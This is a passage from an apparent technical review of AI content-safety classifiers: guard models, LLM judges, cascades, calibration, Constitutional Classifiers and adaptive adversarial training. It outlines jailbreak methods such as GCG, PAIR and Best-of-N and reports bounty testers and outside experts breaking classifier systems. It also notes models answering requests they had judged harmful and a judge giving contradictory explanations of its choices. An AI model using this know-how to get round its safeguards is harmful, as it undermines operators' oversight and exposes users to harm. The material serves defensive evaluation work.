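F1 is a poor measure of whether a classifier follows a changed policy. About half of the items seem to be violations, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 67, the same as PolicyShiftGuard-7B, but a paired score of zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B comes close to this, with a respectable F1 even though it hardly ever changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes.

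On the held-out policies, the specialist PolicyShiftGuard-7B gets more pairs right, but Gemini is correct on more items overall (78.3% against 69.9%), so neither is clearly better.

PolicyShiftGuard-7B had an F1 of 86.8 on policies like those in its training and about 20 points lower on the held-out ones. The 3B version's F1 fell by 38 points. GPT-5.4's F1 was the same on both sets and Gemini's was 7 points higher on the held-out set, which suggests that the specialist had partly learned particular policies. But the F1 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model that Song and colleagues started from, also fell, by 17 points, so the held-out policies may be harder for small models.

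Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. The second uses pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. For each pair, part of the loss is

max(0, m − [s(block) − s(allow)])

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy and m is the gap that the developers want. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the loss is 0.6. The model can reduce this loss only by scoring the same image differently under the two policies.

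The 7B model's F1, averaged over familiar and held-out policies, fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2 after a second stage without this term, but rose to 76.9 with it. Examples with edited policies are therefore not enough by themselves. Training the model to write out its reasoning didn't help either, and gave an average F1 of 64.6. This doesn't contradict the deletion test, where reasoning helped Qwen3-4B, because Qwen3-4B is a general text model that could already reason.

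*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can damage rule-following. Its benchmark, SafeEditBench, has about 60 pairs of images, each with a harmful image and a version edited to remove the harm. Every image has a label under each of five policies, which range from one that permits everything to one that forbids a kiss. QwenGuard-7B, an image guard trained on a fixed taxonomy, averaged 32.8 across the five policies. The general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 48.7, and even the older Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 36.7.

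QwenGuard also lost some of its ability to follow ordinary instructions. On BLINK, a test of visual questions, it scored 12.1, compared with 54.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It sometimes produced a safety assessment when asked to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. When Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data by reinforcement learning, the resulting model scored 45.6 on SafeEditBench and 53.6 on BLINK, so the loss must come largely from the training method.

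The same paper reports a more dramatic but less informative result. A model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy scored 100 under that policy and 0 under each of the other four. Every correct answer in its training was "safe", so it had only one answer to learn. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy harmed performance under the other policies much less. The model's score under the most permissive policy fell from 47.5 to 40.7, and its scores under the three policies in between changed by less than four points.

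PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, the highest result Song and colleagues report on that benchmark. This is better evidence than its scores in its developers' own tests, because they didn't design SafeEditBench. Together with QwenGuard's low score, it suggests that fine-tuning on a fixed policy, rather than specialized training in general, makes classifiers worse at following a changed policy.

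### Written policies for agents

An AI agent can break a rule through a series of acceptable steps, for example by adding several permitted items to a basket until the total exceeds a spending limit. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, built PolicyGuardBench to test this. It has about 60,000 pairs, each made of a written policy and a log of an agent's actions on a website. They trained PolicyGuard-4B on most of these pairs and tested it on the rest:

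| Model | Kind | Accuracy | F1 | Milliseconds per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 90.5% | 88.8 | 305 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | Specialist, trained on written policies | 90.1% | 87.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 89.8% | 86.8 | 1,238 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | General | 69.0% | 53.5 | 25.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Other specialist | 42.4% | 59.5 | 175 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Other specialist | 57.5% | 0.2 | 40 |

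Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct into PolicyGuard-4B raised accuracy by 21 points and made the small model as accurate as a much larger one. The Llama Guards didn't follow the policies at all. About 42% of the pairs are violations, but judging by the scores, Llama Guard 4 flagged nearly every log and Llama Guard 2 passed nearly every one.

Wen and colleagues separated training and test data by log, so the same policy can appear in both, and the 90.1% doesn't measure performance on new policies. Their second experiment comes closer to measuring this by leaving out one type of website at a time, such as shopping sites or maps, and training on the others. Each policy belongs to one type of website, so the policies for the type left out were also new to the model. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the type left out and 93.3% on the familiar ones.

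That loss is much smaller than PolicyShiftGuard's on its held-out policies. But GPT-4o drafted all the agent policies from the same kind of instruction, and an operator's own rules would probably differ more. In a check of 287 pairs, people agreed with 89.8% of the benchmark's labels, so small differences between models that score around 90% mean little.

### The cost of changing a rule

An operator who changes a rule for a fixed classifier has to find the affected training examples, relabel them, retrain the model and choose a new threshold. Checking 50,000 examples at 30 seconds each would take a reviewer about 417 hours. The method behind PolicyShiftBench can avoid much of that work. Song and colleagues recorded about 53 facts for each of 8,973 images, so a program can relabel the whole collection under any new rule that depends only on those facts.

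With a policy-conditioned classifier or a generalist judge, the operator can rewrite a sentence of the policy and apply the new rule to the next request. But the model has to process the policy with every request. A 1,000-token policy adds a billion input tokens a day to a service that receives a million daily requests.

Reasoning about the rules can add even more time. In Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B took 0.24 seconds per item without reasoning and 8.4 seconds with it. Their guard, LPG, replaces the written reasoning with ten internal steps that produce no text. It took 0.75 seconds and was 72.2% accurate on the harder version of DynaBench, compared with 65.0% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. SingGuard has a mode that reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain. This reduced the average time from 7.28 to 0.67 seconds and lowered accuracy on the dynamic-rule test by only 0.3 points.

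An operator with heavy traffic and frequently changing rules has good reason to consider a small specialist trained on many policies. PolicyGuard-4B processed logs about 14 times as fast as Llama 3.3 70B with almost the same accuracy, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B took 0.16 seconds per image, while Gemini took about 6 seconds. An operator with little traffic may prefer a generalist, which needs no special hardware or training.

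Either way, the operator should test the new wording before relying on it. The furniture shop could collect 20 replies that only offer a discount and 20 that also break another rule, run them all under the old and new policies, and count how many get the right verdict under both. This would show whether the classifier still enforces the deleted rule, and it requires 40 labelled replies instead of a relabelled dataset.

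## Where general models fail as judges

Rewording a generalist judge's instruction can change many of its verdicts even when the rules stay the same. Tests have also found that some generalists often fail to give a verdict, some apply an idea of harm that differs from the operator's, and one did suspiciously well on text written by a related model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, found that AI judges did little better than chance, but all the judges it tested were specialists, so it is only indirect evidence against generalists.

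### Sensitivity to wording

The most extreme case is the Llama-3.1-8B judge that Fomin gave four instructions for detecting hidden injections. It judged the same 10,054 prompts under each one:

| Instruction | Detection, hidden injections | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

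Naming the attack raised detection and lowered the false-positive rate, so the plain question evidently left out something the model needed. The security-analyst role seems mainly to have made the model flag more requests of all kinds, including 40.6% of the ordinary requests in one harmless dataset. A researcher would conclude that the model can't detect injections after trying only the plain question, or that it catches nearly all of them after looking only at the detection rate with the security-analyst role.

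Wording matters for newer models too, not just small, old ones like Llama-3.1-8B. In the three-wording test by Waibl and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was 93.9% accurate with the short question and 86.1% accurate with a longer instruction that mentioned usage policies. It flagged no harmless requests with either wording, so the whole drop came from detecting fewer harmful ones (about 82%, down from 92%). With the longer instruction, Mistral Large 3 improved slightly, from 94.5% to 96.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by ten points. GPT-5.2's lead over Claude therefore shrank from 19.4 points to 1.6.

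Waibl and colleagues suggest that a longer instruction may lead some models to overthink and invent innocent readings of a request, but they didn't test this. The task also differs, because under both instructions the model judges whether a prompt is harmful, but under the longer one it also judges whether answering would break general usage policies. A model could reasonably decide that a prompt is harmful but that answering it wouldn't break those policies.

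### Why an operator can't tune a text verdict

Each instruction in Fomin's table gives one detection rate and one false-positive rate, and the operator can't adjust either without changing the instruction. Suppose a judge assigns the word "harmful" a probability of 45% for one request, 30% for a second and 2% for a third. It will normally answer "harmless" to all three, and the operator can't tell from those answers that the first two were much closer calls. If the operator could see the probabilities, they could set a threshold of 25% and flag those two.

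An operator who has only text verdicts can reach intermediate rates by choosing between two instructions at random. To get a false-positive rate of 5% from Fomin's judge, the operator could use the security-analyst instruction for about one request in ten and the three examples for the rest. Detection would be about 51%. But the same request might pass once and fail a minute later, which makes this an awkward way to run a filter.

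Some providers reveal the probabilities of a model's output tokens, and an operator can turn these into a score, as Google's team did with GPT-4. An operator can also ask the same question ten times with random sampling and count the "harmful" answers, but this gives only a rough score and costs ten times as much.

### Replies without a verdict

In early 2025, Mariaccia and colleagues left Llama models out of their comparison because every version they tried failed more than half the time to answer a one-line question about harm. Llama models don't fail this way under every instruction, since Fomin got usable verdicts from Llama-3.1-8B with four different ones. A fifth, which asked the model to reason before answering, produced no readable verdicts on attack prompts because the reasoning hit the length limit first.

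Most of the newer generalists that Waibl and colleagues tested nearly always returned a verdict, and GPT-5.2 returned one for all 21,277 jailbreak and injection prompts. But gpt-oss-20b returned no verdict for 19.7% of plain requests and 24.9% of jailbreak and injection prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned none for 10.3% of jailbreak and injection prompts. Across identical runs on the 1,400 plain requests, the number of missing verdicts from gpt-oss-20b ranged from 260 to 299.

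How an operator should handle these failures depends on their cause. On the jailbreak and injection prompts, gpt-oss-20b's failures were mostly refusals, as if the user had asked it to carry out the request. It refused about 27% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, so an operator could reasonably count a refusal as a flag. Its detection rate on jailbreaks would then trail gpt-oss-120b's by 11.1 points instead of 18.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures were mostly replies that hit the length limit before giving a label. Over half of those were on harmless prompts, so counting them as flags would block many innocent users.

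The provider of a hosted judge may also block a request before the model answers. When Waibl and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 requests about harm to minors, Google's filters blocked about 42 of them. An operator's software has to treat such blocks as flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions.

### Answering requests they call harmful

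A model can also recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Mariaccia and colleagues compared how models classified prompts with how they responded to the same prompts in normal use. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had called harmful, and Mistral Large more than 50%. According to the caption of their chart, the figures also include refusals of requests a model had called harmless, so the actual shares may be lower. Both models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

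Some of these answers may have been appropriate. Mariaccia and colleagues call a model coherent if it declines requests it labels as harmful. By that standard, a model is incoherent if it labels a question about suicide as harmful and then tells the user where to find help.

The finding is partly good news for operators choosing a judge, because a model can flag requests that it would otherwise answer despite its refusal training. Asking Mistral Large to classify requests before replying would have stopped many of the ones it answered. The finding also means that operators can't infer how well a model will classify requests from how often it refuses them in conversation.

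### Inability or the developer's policy

When a generalist passes a harmful request, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised the subject and decided that the request was acceptable. Waibl and colleagues' results by category help to separate these explanations, because most of their requests also appear in the output test with a harmful reply. These are detection rates:

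| Classifier | Self-harm, requests | Self-harm, replies | Privacy, requests | Privacy, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | 89.0% | 48.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 87.4% | 48.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.6% | 95.2% | 93.2% | 97.0% |
| Ministral 3B | 96.2% | 94.4% | 80.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (specialist) | 91.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

The Claude models and GPT-5.2 recognise harmful material about self-harm, since they flag at least 87% of the replies, but they flag far fewer of the requests. This may be because their developers want a chatbot to respond supportively to a person in distress, so the models don't treat the person's question as misuse. The replies are also more explicit than the requests, which makes them easier to classify, but Qwen3Guard flags the same share of both.

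Claude's ten-point gain from a longer instruction is more direct evidence, because the instruction changed the model's verdicts without changing its knowledge. At least some of its original misses therefore came from how it interpreted the question. Adding the list of harm categories to the longer instruction brought no further gain. The remaining misses could reflect inability or an ingrained policy that these instructions didn't override. GPT-5.2's failure on ASCII art looks more like inability, because it caught most of the same requests when they were disguised in other ways.

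A judge's explanation of its verdict may not be reliable. In a small experiment, Waibl and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 two stories and asked which one was evaluating it. They then asked about its choice in seven separate follow-ups, each starting from the same answer. Claude gave confident explanations that contradicted one another and changed with the framing of the question. The experiment involved only one model and wasn't about harm, but it's a reason to test a judge with altered instructions instead of relying on its explanations.

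### Test data written by a related model

A judge's score can also be inflated when a related model wrote some of the test requests. In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of every other classifier. An uncensored Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests, so Waibl and colleagues suspected that Ministral was picking up stylistic traces of a related model. They had a model from outside the benchmark paraphrase those requests. Ministral's detection rate fell to about 94%, while no other classifier's changed much.

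Only about a third of the harmful requests were paraphrased, so a drop of three points overall means a drop of roughly nine points on those requests. If the paraphrases had just been harder to understand, other classifiers should have lost accuracy too. The result therefore supports the suspicion, though it doesn't show what Ministral had been responding to.

In the final dataset, most classifiers still do slightly better on the generated requests than on the rest, by a median of 2.8 points. The Mistral-based classifiers no longer stand out, with gaps of 1.2 to 4.9 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the largest gaps, at 19.6 and 12.2 points. Haiku helped choose which generated requests to keep, and Waibl and colleagues can't rule out that it favoured ones that are easy for Claude models. But OpenAI's moderation classifier, which has no such connection, has a gap of 9.9 points,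 so Haiku's selection probably isn't the whole explanation.

Paraphrasing can weaken these traces without removing them. The output test contains only generated replies, so Waibl and colleagues had no human-written replies to compare them with and assumed that paraphrasing worked there too. Ministral 3B has the highest detection rate on that test.

### Judging replies to jailbreaks

Jailbreak researchers often measure an attack's success by counting how many of the attacked model's replies a judge labels harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four such judges (Aegis Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier) with people. The paper calls them LLM judges, but developers had fine-tuned all four for this kind of task.

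The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They sent some requests directly and altered others using four attacks. GCG appends a string optimised to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, and GCG-REINFORCE optimises the string using a judge's scores. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions of the request with random character changes.

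People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers to rate the other 4,272. When they checked 90 of the labels, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

The main comparison used 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). It varied with the attack, the category of harm and the model that wrote the reply. For instance, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58% accurate on those of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Changing the threshold wouldn't have helped much, because JailJudge's AUC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending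 on the attack.

Earlier studies found that general models used as judges agree closely with people on ordinary replies. These are easier to classify because a refusal usually opens with an apology and a harmful answer goes straight to the instructions. Attacks can break that pattern. A GCG attack may produce a reply that opens by agreeing eagerly and then turns into nonsense, and a garbled request may get a confident answer to a different question. A judge that relies on tone or a few alarming words will classify both replies as harmful.

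Distortion can't be the only cause, because replies to direct requests were among the hardest for Llama-3.1-8B to judge. The result also depends on the sample, since the researchers had people label only replies that another specialist, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, and 900 are plain refusals that every judge correctly labels safe. If a judge is right on half of the other 100, its accuracy is 50% on those and 95% overall. The coin-flip result applies only to the difficult replies left after filtering, and it doesn't measure how well judges handle harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed.

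The judges may also have defined harm differently from the human raters, who counted a partial answer full of warnings as harmful. But a judge that was only stricter or more lenient should still give the worst replies the highest scores, so its AUC would be well above 0.5.

When measuring attacks, a judge's accuracy on the difficult cases matters most. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) as harmful. Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because if a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, an attack that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly get a false success. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which in one comparison moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. They also recommend collecting several flagged replies per request. If each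 had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five of them would include at least one harmful reply 71% of the time.

Generalist judges might do better on these replies, but the study didn't include any. One reason for doubt is a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, that an apologetic opening alone could shift the preferences of language models used as safety evaluators by up to 98%. The human labels are public, so other researchers could run GPT-5.2 or Claude on the same replies, ideally with several instructions.

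The average of the four specialists' scores still had no clear correlation with the human ratings. Majority voting improves accuracy little when the judges are weak, even if their errors are independent. Three judges who are each right 55% of the time would produce a correct majority only 57% of the time. The four specialists also tended to make the same mistakes. One was 54% accurate overall but only 17% accurate on replies the other three had all misjudged.

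The researchers also tested whether agreement between judges could at least identify the reliable verdicts. For a share p of judges that call a reply harmful, they measured agreement as

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. On several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges consistently contradicted the human labels.

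## Combining both kinds of classifier and keeping them current

An operator can use specialist and generalist judges together. A specialist that needs little compute can screen all traffic and pass doubtful cases to a generalist, several judges can vote, or a generalist can write training data for a specialist. Anthropic has published the most detailed results on such combinations. Its classifiers now need far less compute than they used to, and paid testers rarely get past them, but outside experts have broken at least one version. Every combination also needs updating, because attacks and ordinary traffic keep changing.

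### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap classifier scores every request. It blocks those that score above an upper threshold, allows those below a lower one, and escalates the rest to a stronger classifier. The results follow from three formulas:

expected cost per request = c₁ + e·c₂

overall detection rate = b + u·d

overall false-positive rate = b′ + u′·f

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and the strong classifier, and e is the share of all requests that the cheap one escalates. The cheap classifier blocks a share b of harmful requests outright and escalates a share u of them, and the strong classifier flags a share d of the harmful requests it receives. For harmless requests, the same three shares are b′, u′ and f.

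Suppose an operator checks a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At the prices given earlier, a batched Qwen3Guard-8B would cost about $11 for all of them and GPT-5.2 about $950. The error rates in this example are invented:

| | Harmful replies (1,000) | Harmless replies (999,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Guard blocks outright | 600 (60%) | 999 (0.1%) |
| Guard escalates | 350 (35%) | 49,950 (5%) |
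| Generalist flags, of those escalated | 315 (90%) | 999 (2%) |
| Total flagged | 915 (91.5%) | 1,998 (0.2%) |

The guard escalates about 5% of all replies, so the daily cost is $11 + 0.05 × $950, or roughly $59. If the traffic changed and the guard escalated 20%, the cost would rise to about $201.

The generalist never receives the 50 harmful replies that the guard allowed, so even a perfect generalist could raise detection to at most 95%. The operator also cannot take d from a published benchmark, because the escalated replies are harder than average. If the two classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, the generalist will also miss many of the harmful replies that are escalated.

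### When confidence doesn't match accuracy

A cascade works only if the cheap classifier is unsure about the cases it would get wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this for nine guard models available in 2024. They sorted each guard's N verdicts into groups Bₘ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

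ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose a guard gives 80 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 68 (85%) right, and gives 20 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 12 (60%) right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0%, or 8%.

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. The original Llama Guard averaged 28.5% and reached 68.1% on harmful requests from HarmBench. Confidence in a yes-or-no verdict can't fall below 50%, so a gap that large between confidence and accuracy can arise only if many confident verdicts are wrong. In a cascade, Llama Guard would have allowed many of those requests without a second check.

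On prompts disguised by jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%, and Liu and colleagues treat that ECE as a warning about its reliability. But an F1 that high means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more than that share to the ECE. If both figures cover the same verdicts, at least 21 points of the ECE must come from groups of verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence suggested. Underconfidence mostly wastes money on escalations, rather than letting harmful requests through as overconfidence does.

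The guards' confidence was generally more accurate for replies to jailbreaks than for the jailbreak prompts. Its accuracy also depended on which model wrote the reply. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on replies from Qwen and 37.3% on replies from Koala, an older chatbot. An operator who replaces the main model may therefore need new thresholds, even if the guard and the users stay the same.

Rescaling the scores helps only partly. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of a verdict by a constant T, so with T = 2 a confidence of 95% becomes about 81%. Temperature scaling lowered Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts from 28.5% to 26.3%, and WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%. It keeps requests in the same order, so a harmful request that scored as safer than most harmless ones still does. Another method, which corrects for the verdict a guard gives on a blank text, lowered Llama Guard's ECE to 25.8%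 but raised WildGuard's to 24.1%.

An operator can look for confident mistakes by also sending the generalist a random sample of the allowed replies. In the example above, a 1% sample would cost about $9 a day but would include only one missed harmful reply every two days on average, so the operator would need weeks of samples to notice a moderate change.

### Voting and distillation

In a vote, every model classifies every request, so a confident mistake by a lightweight classifier doesn't stop the others from checking the request. Mariaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 vote on 100 harmful and harmless prompts, using the same one-line instruction for each model. The majority vote detected 94% of the harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model. GPT-4o was the only single model with a lower false-positive rate than the vote.

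The researchers call the result preliminary. If half of the prompts were harmful, the gain amounts to two prompts. For comparison, if three judges each detect a share p of harmful prompts and their errors are independent, a majority vote detects

3p² − 2p³

which is 97.2% when p is 90%. A real vote will usually fall short of that, because some judges are weaker than the best one and judges share errors. The operator also has to pay for three models and wait for at least two of them.

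With distillation, the operator pays for the generalist only while building the specialist. The generalist writes or labels training examples, and a smaller model learns to reproduce its verdicts. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both learned partly from labels of this kind. The generalist can also supply a probability instead of a yes or no. If it gives a request a probability q of being harmful and the specialist gives it p, the training loss is

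−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q. A request that the generalist scores at 60% therefore trains the specialist to output 60%, while a plain "harmful" label would train it to output 100%.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Anthropic's method, which begins with a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals. A general model without refusal training writes requests and replies for every subject. The team then expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding jailbreak wording, and fine-tunes Claude models on the result. If the list changes, the team can generate new data instead of relabelling old examples by hand.

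One classifier checks the prompt. Another scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score becomes too high.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works for nearly all questions in a domain. It offered up to $15,000 for success on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for use in a product.

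Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The guarded system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training data, compared with 14% for the same main model without classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

Those figures are for classifiers that cover only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same method to the prototype's broader list, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. The paid testers tested neither of the improved versions. The paper therefore shows strong resistance to human testers and a low refusal rate, but in different systems.

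It also contains a rare comparison of specialists and generalist judges from the same developer. The team prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the classifier with a plain instruction, with reasoning before the verdict, and with 32 examples from the specialists' training data. Although the specialists were built from a smaller model, they blocked more jailbreaks than any of these three versions, and they added fewer refusals and used less computing. Anthropic chose the specialists' thresholds partly on its own collection of jailbreaks, which may have given them an advantage. The team had begun with prompted classifiers and switched to fine-tuning because it let them correct particular weaknesses and required less computing.

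### A cheaper successor

A reply can look harmless to a classifier that doesn't receive the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. They then tried to make it cheaper. Testers had eight target questions, and the table counts an attack as a serious vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them:

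| System | Computing cost, relative to old design | Test attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, the screening classifier costs a third as much as the stronger one and escalates about 10% of traffic. By the cost formula, the total is 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of the cost of running the stronger classifier on everything. Screening accounts for 77% of that total, so the remaining savings had to come mainly from a cheaper screen. (Much of the drop from 150% to 27.8% came from newer and more efficient classifiers, not from the cascade.)

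The team therefore replaced the screening classifier with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the log-odds from the probe and from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5:

z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than another fine-tuned classifier's did, which suggests that the probe's errors were more independent. The team chose the weights for this comparison on the test data, so the gain may be slightly inflated.

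Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score after every token. If a conversation turns harmful only in its last sentence, ordinary training also pushes the probe to flag the harmless opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave the loss at position t the weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, τ is a setting and the sum runs over all positions s. A low score on the harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the loss, while one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot. The averaging also keeps a single odd token from stopping a reply.

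Probes lost considerable accuracy on unfamiliar datasets in Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests. This probe has a narrower scope, covering only one group of subjects. The second classifier can correct its false alarms but not its misses.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the version with the probe and found no universal jailbreak. Its rate of serious vulnerabilities is the lowest of the four, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If this version were as vulnerable as the old design, testers would still find one or none in that many attempts about 15% of the time. The bounty terms and questions also changed between some of the tests. The evidence that this version costs less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it resists attacks better.

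The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is smaller. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Updating a classifier after deployment

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak in use can train the classifier on it. One example is too few, so *Rapid Response* (2024) proposed having a language model generate many variants of a few observed attacks and fine-tuning a guard model on them. In its tests, this made the observed kinds of attack succeed far less often and helped against related ones, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The method limits how long an attack remains useful, but it can't stop the first successful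 uses, and it depends on someone noticing them.

Ordinary traffic can also change without any new attack. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares new comments with a reference set and retrains a small toxicity classifier if any of several measures crosses its threshold. The measures include changes in vocabulary, in comments attacking particular groups, in the classifier's uncertainty and in the share of toxic comments it misses.

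In later data from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, the overall change in language was 0.08, below the alarm threshold of 0.30, so monitoring language alone would not have triggered an alarm. But the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, which triggered a separate alarm.

The system then retrained on 800 selected comments. It aimed for 60% toxic comments that the classifier was likely to miss, 25% harmless ones that it was likely to flag, and 15% on which it was uncertain. These are the results before and after, with false-positive rates calculated from the published figures:

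| Test set | Detection before | Detection after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5% | 87.8% | about 21% | about 21% |
| DynaHate | 71.1% | 85.2% | about 63% | about 71% |

The gain on Civil Comments is smaller but more convincing, because the classifier caught more toxic comments without flagging more harmless ones. Much of the gain on DynaHate, a set of hate speech written to fool classifiers, came with extra false alarms, and the updated classifier still flagged most of the harmless text.

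Xin and colleagues also chose the updated classifier's threshold on DynaHate data, aiming for 85% detection, while the original classifier kept a threshold chosen on older data. Resetting the threshold alone might have produced much of the improvement, but they didn't test this. Both the selection of examples and some of the alarms used correct labels, which an operator would have only after people reviewed the comments.

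In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) updated a guard, Qwen3Guard, before deployment by training it against a program that keeps generating new disguised prompts. In each round, the program disguised harmful and harmless prompts to make the current guard misjudge them, and the guard then trained on both the disguised and original versions.

On nine sets of harmful prompts, the finished guard detected an average of 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard. A guard trained on an equally large but fixed set of attacks, generated by the final version of the program, detected 89.6%. Adjusting the attacks to the guard's current weaknesses therefore added about five percentage points beyond the benefit of more training data.

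Attacks from families that the researchers had kept out of training succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guard and 26% of the time against the final one. This is better evidence of how the guard handles unfamiliar attacks than the average over public benchmarks, which may resemble the training data.

Including disguised harmless prompts in the training data reduced false alarms. The guard allowed 80% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. It allowed 59% when trained without disguised harmless prompts, and 25% when trained with no harmless prompts at all. Both variants detected more harmful prompts than the full guard did, so a developer who tracked only detection would have chosen a worse guard.

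### Adaptive attackers and the cost of breaking a system

The research organisation FAR.AI reports on its page *Model Evaluation* that adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences, including some with several layers of filters. Measuring how much time or money it takes to break a system is therefore more useful than testing whether anyone can break it.

FAR.AI estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 combinations that experts had assembled. They counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains, four concerned with weapons and one with cyberattacks. The costs are for finding one universal jailbreak by random search:

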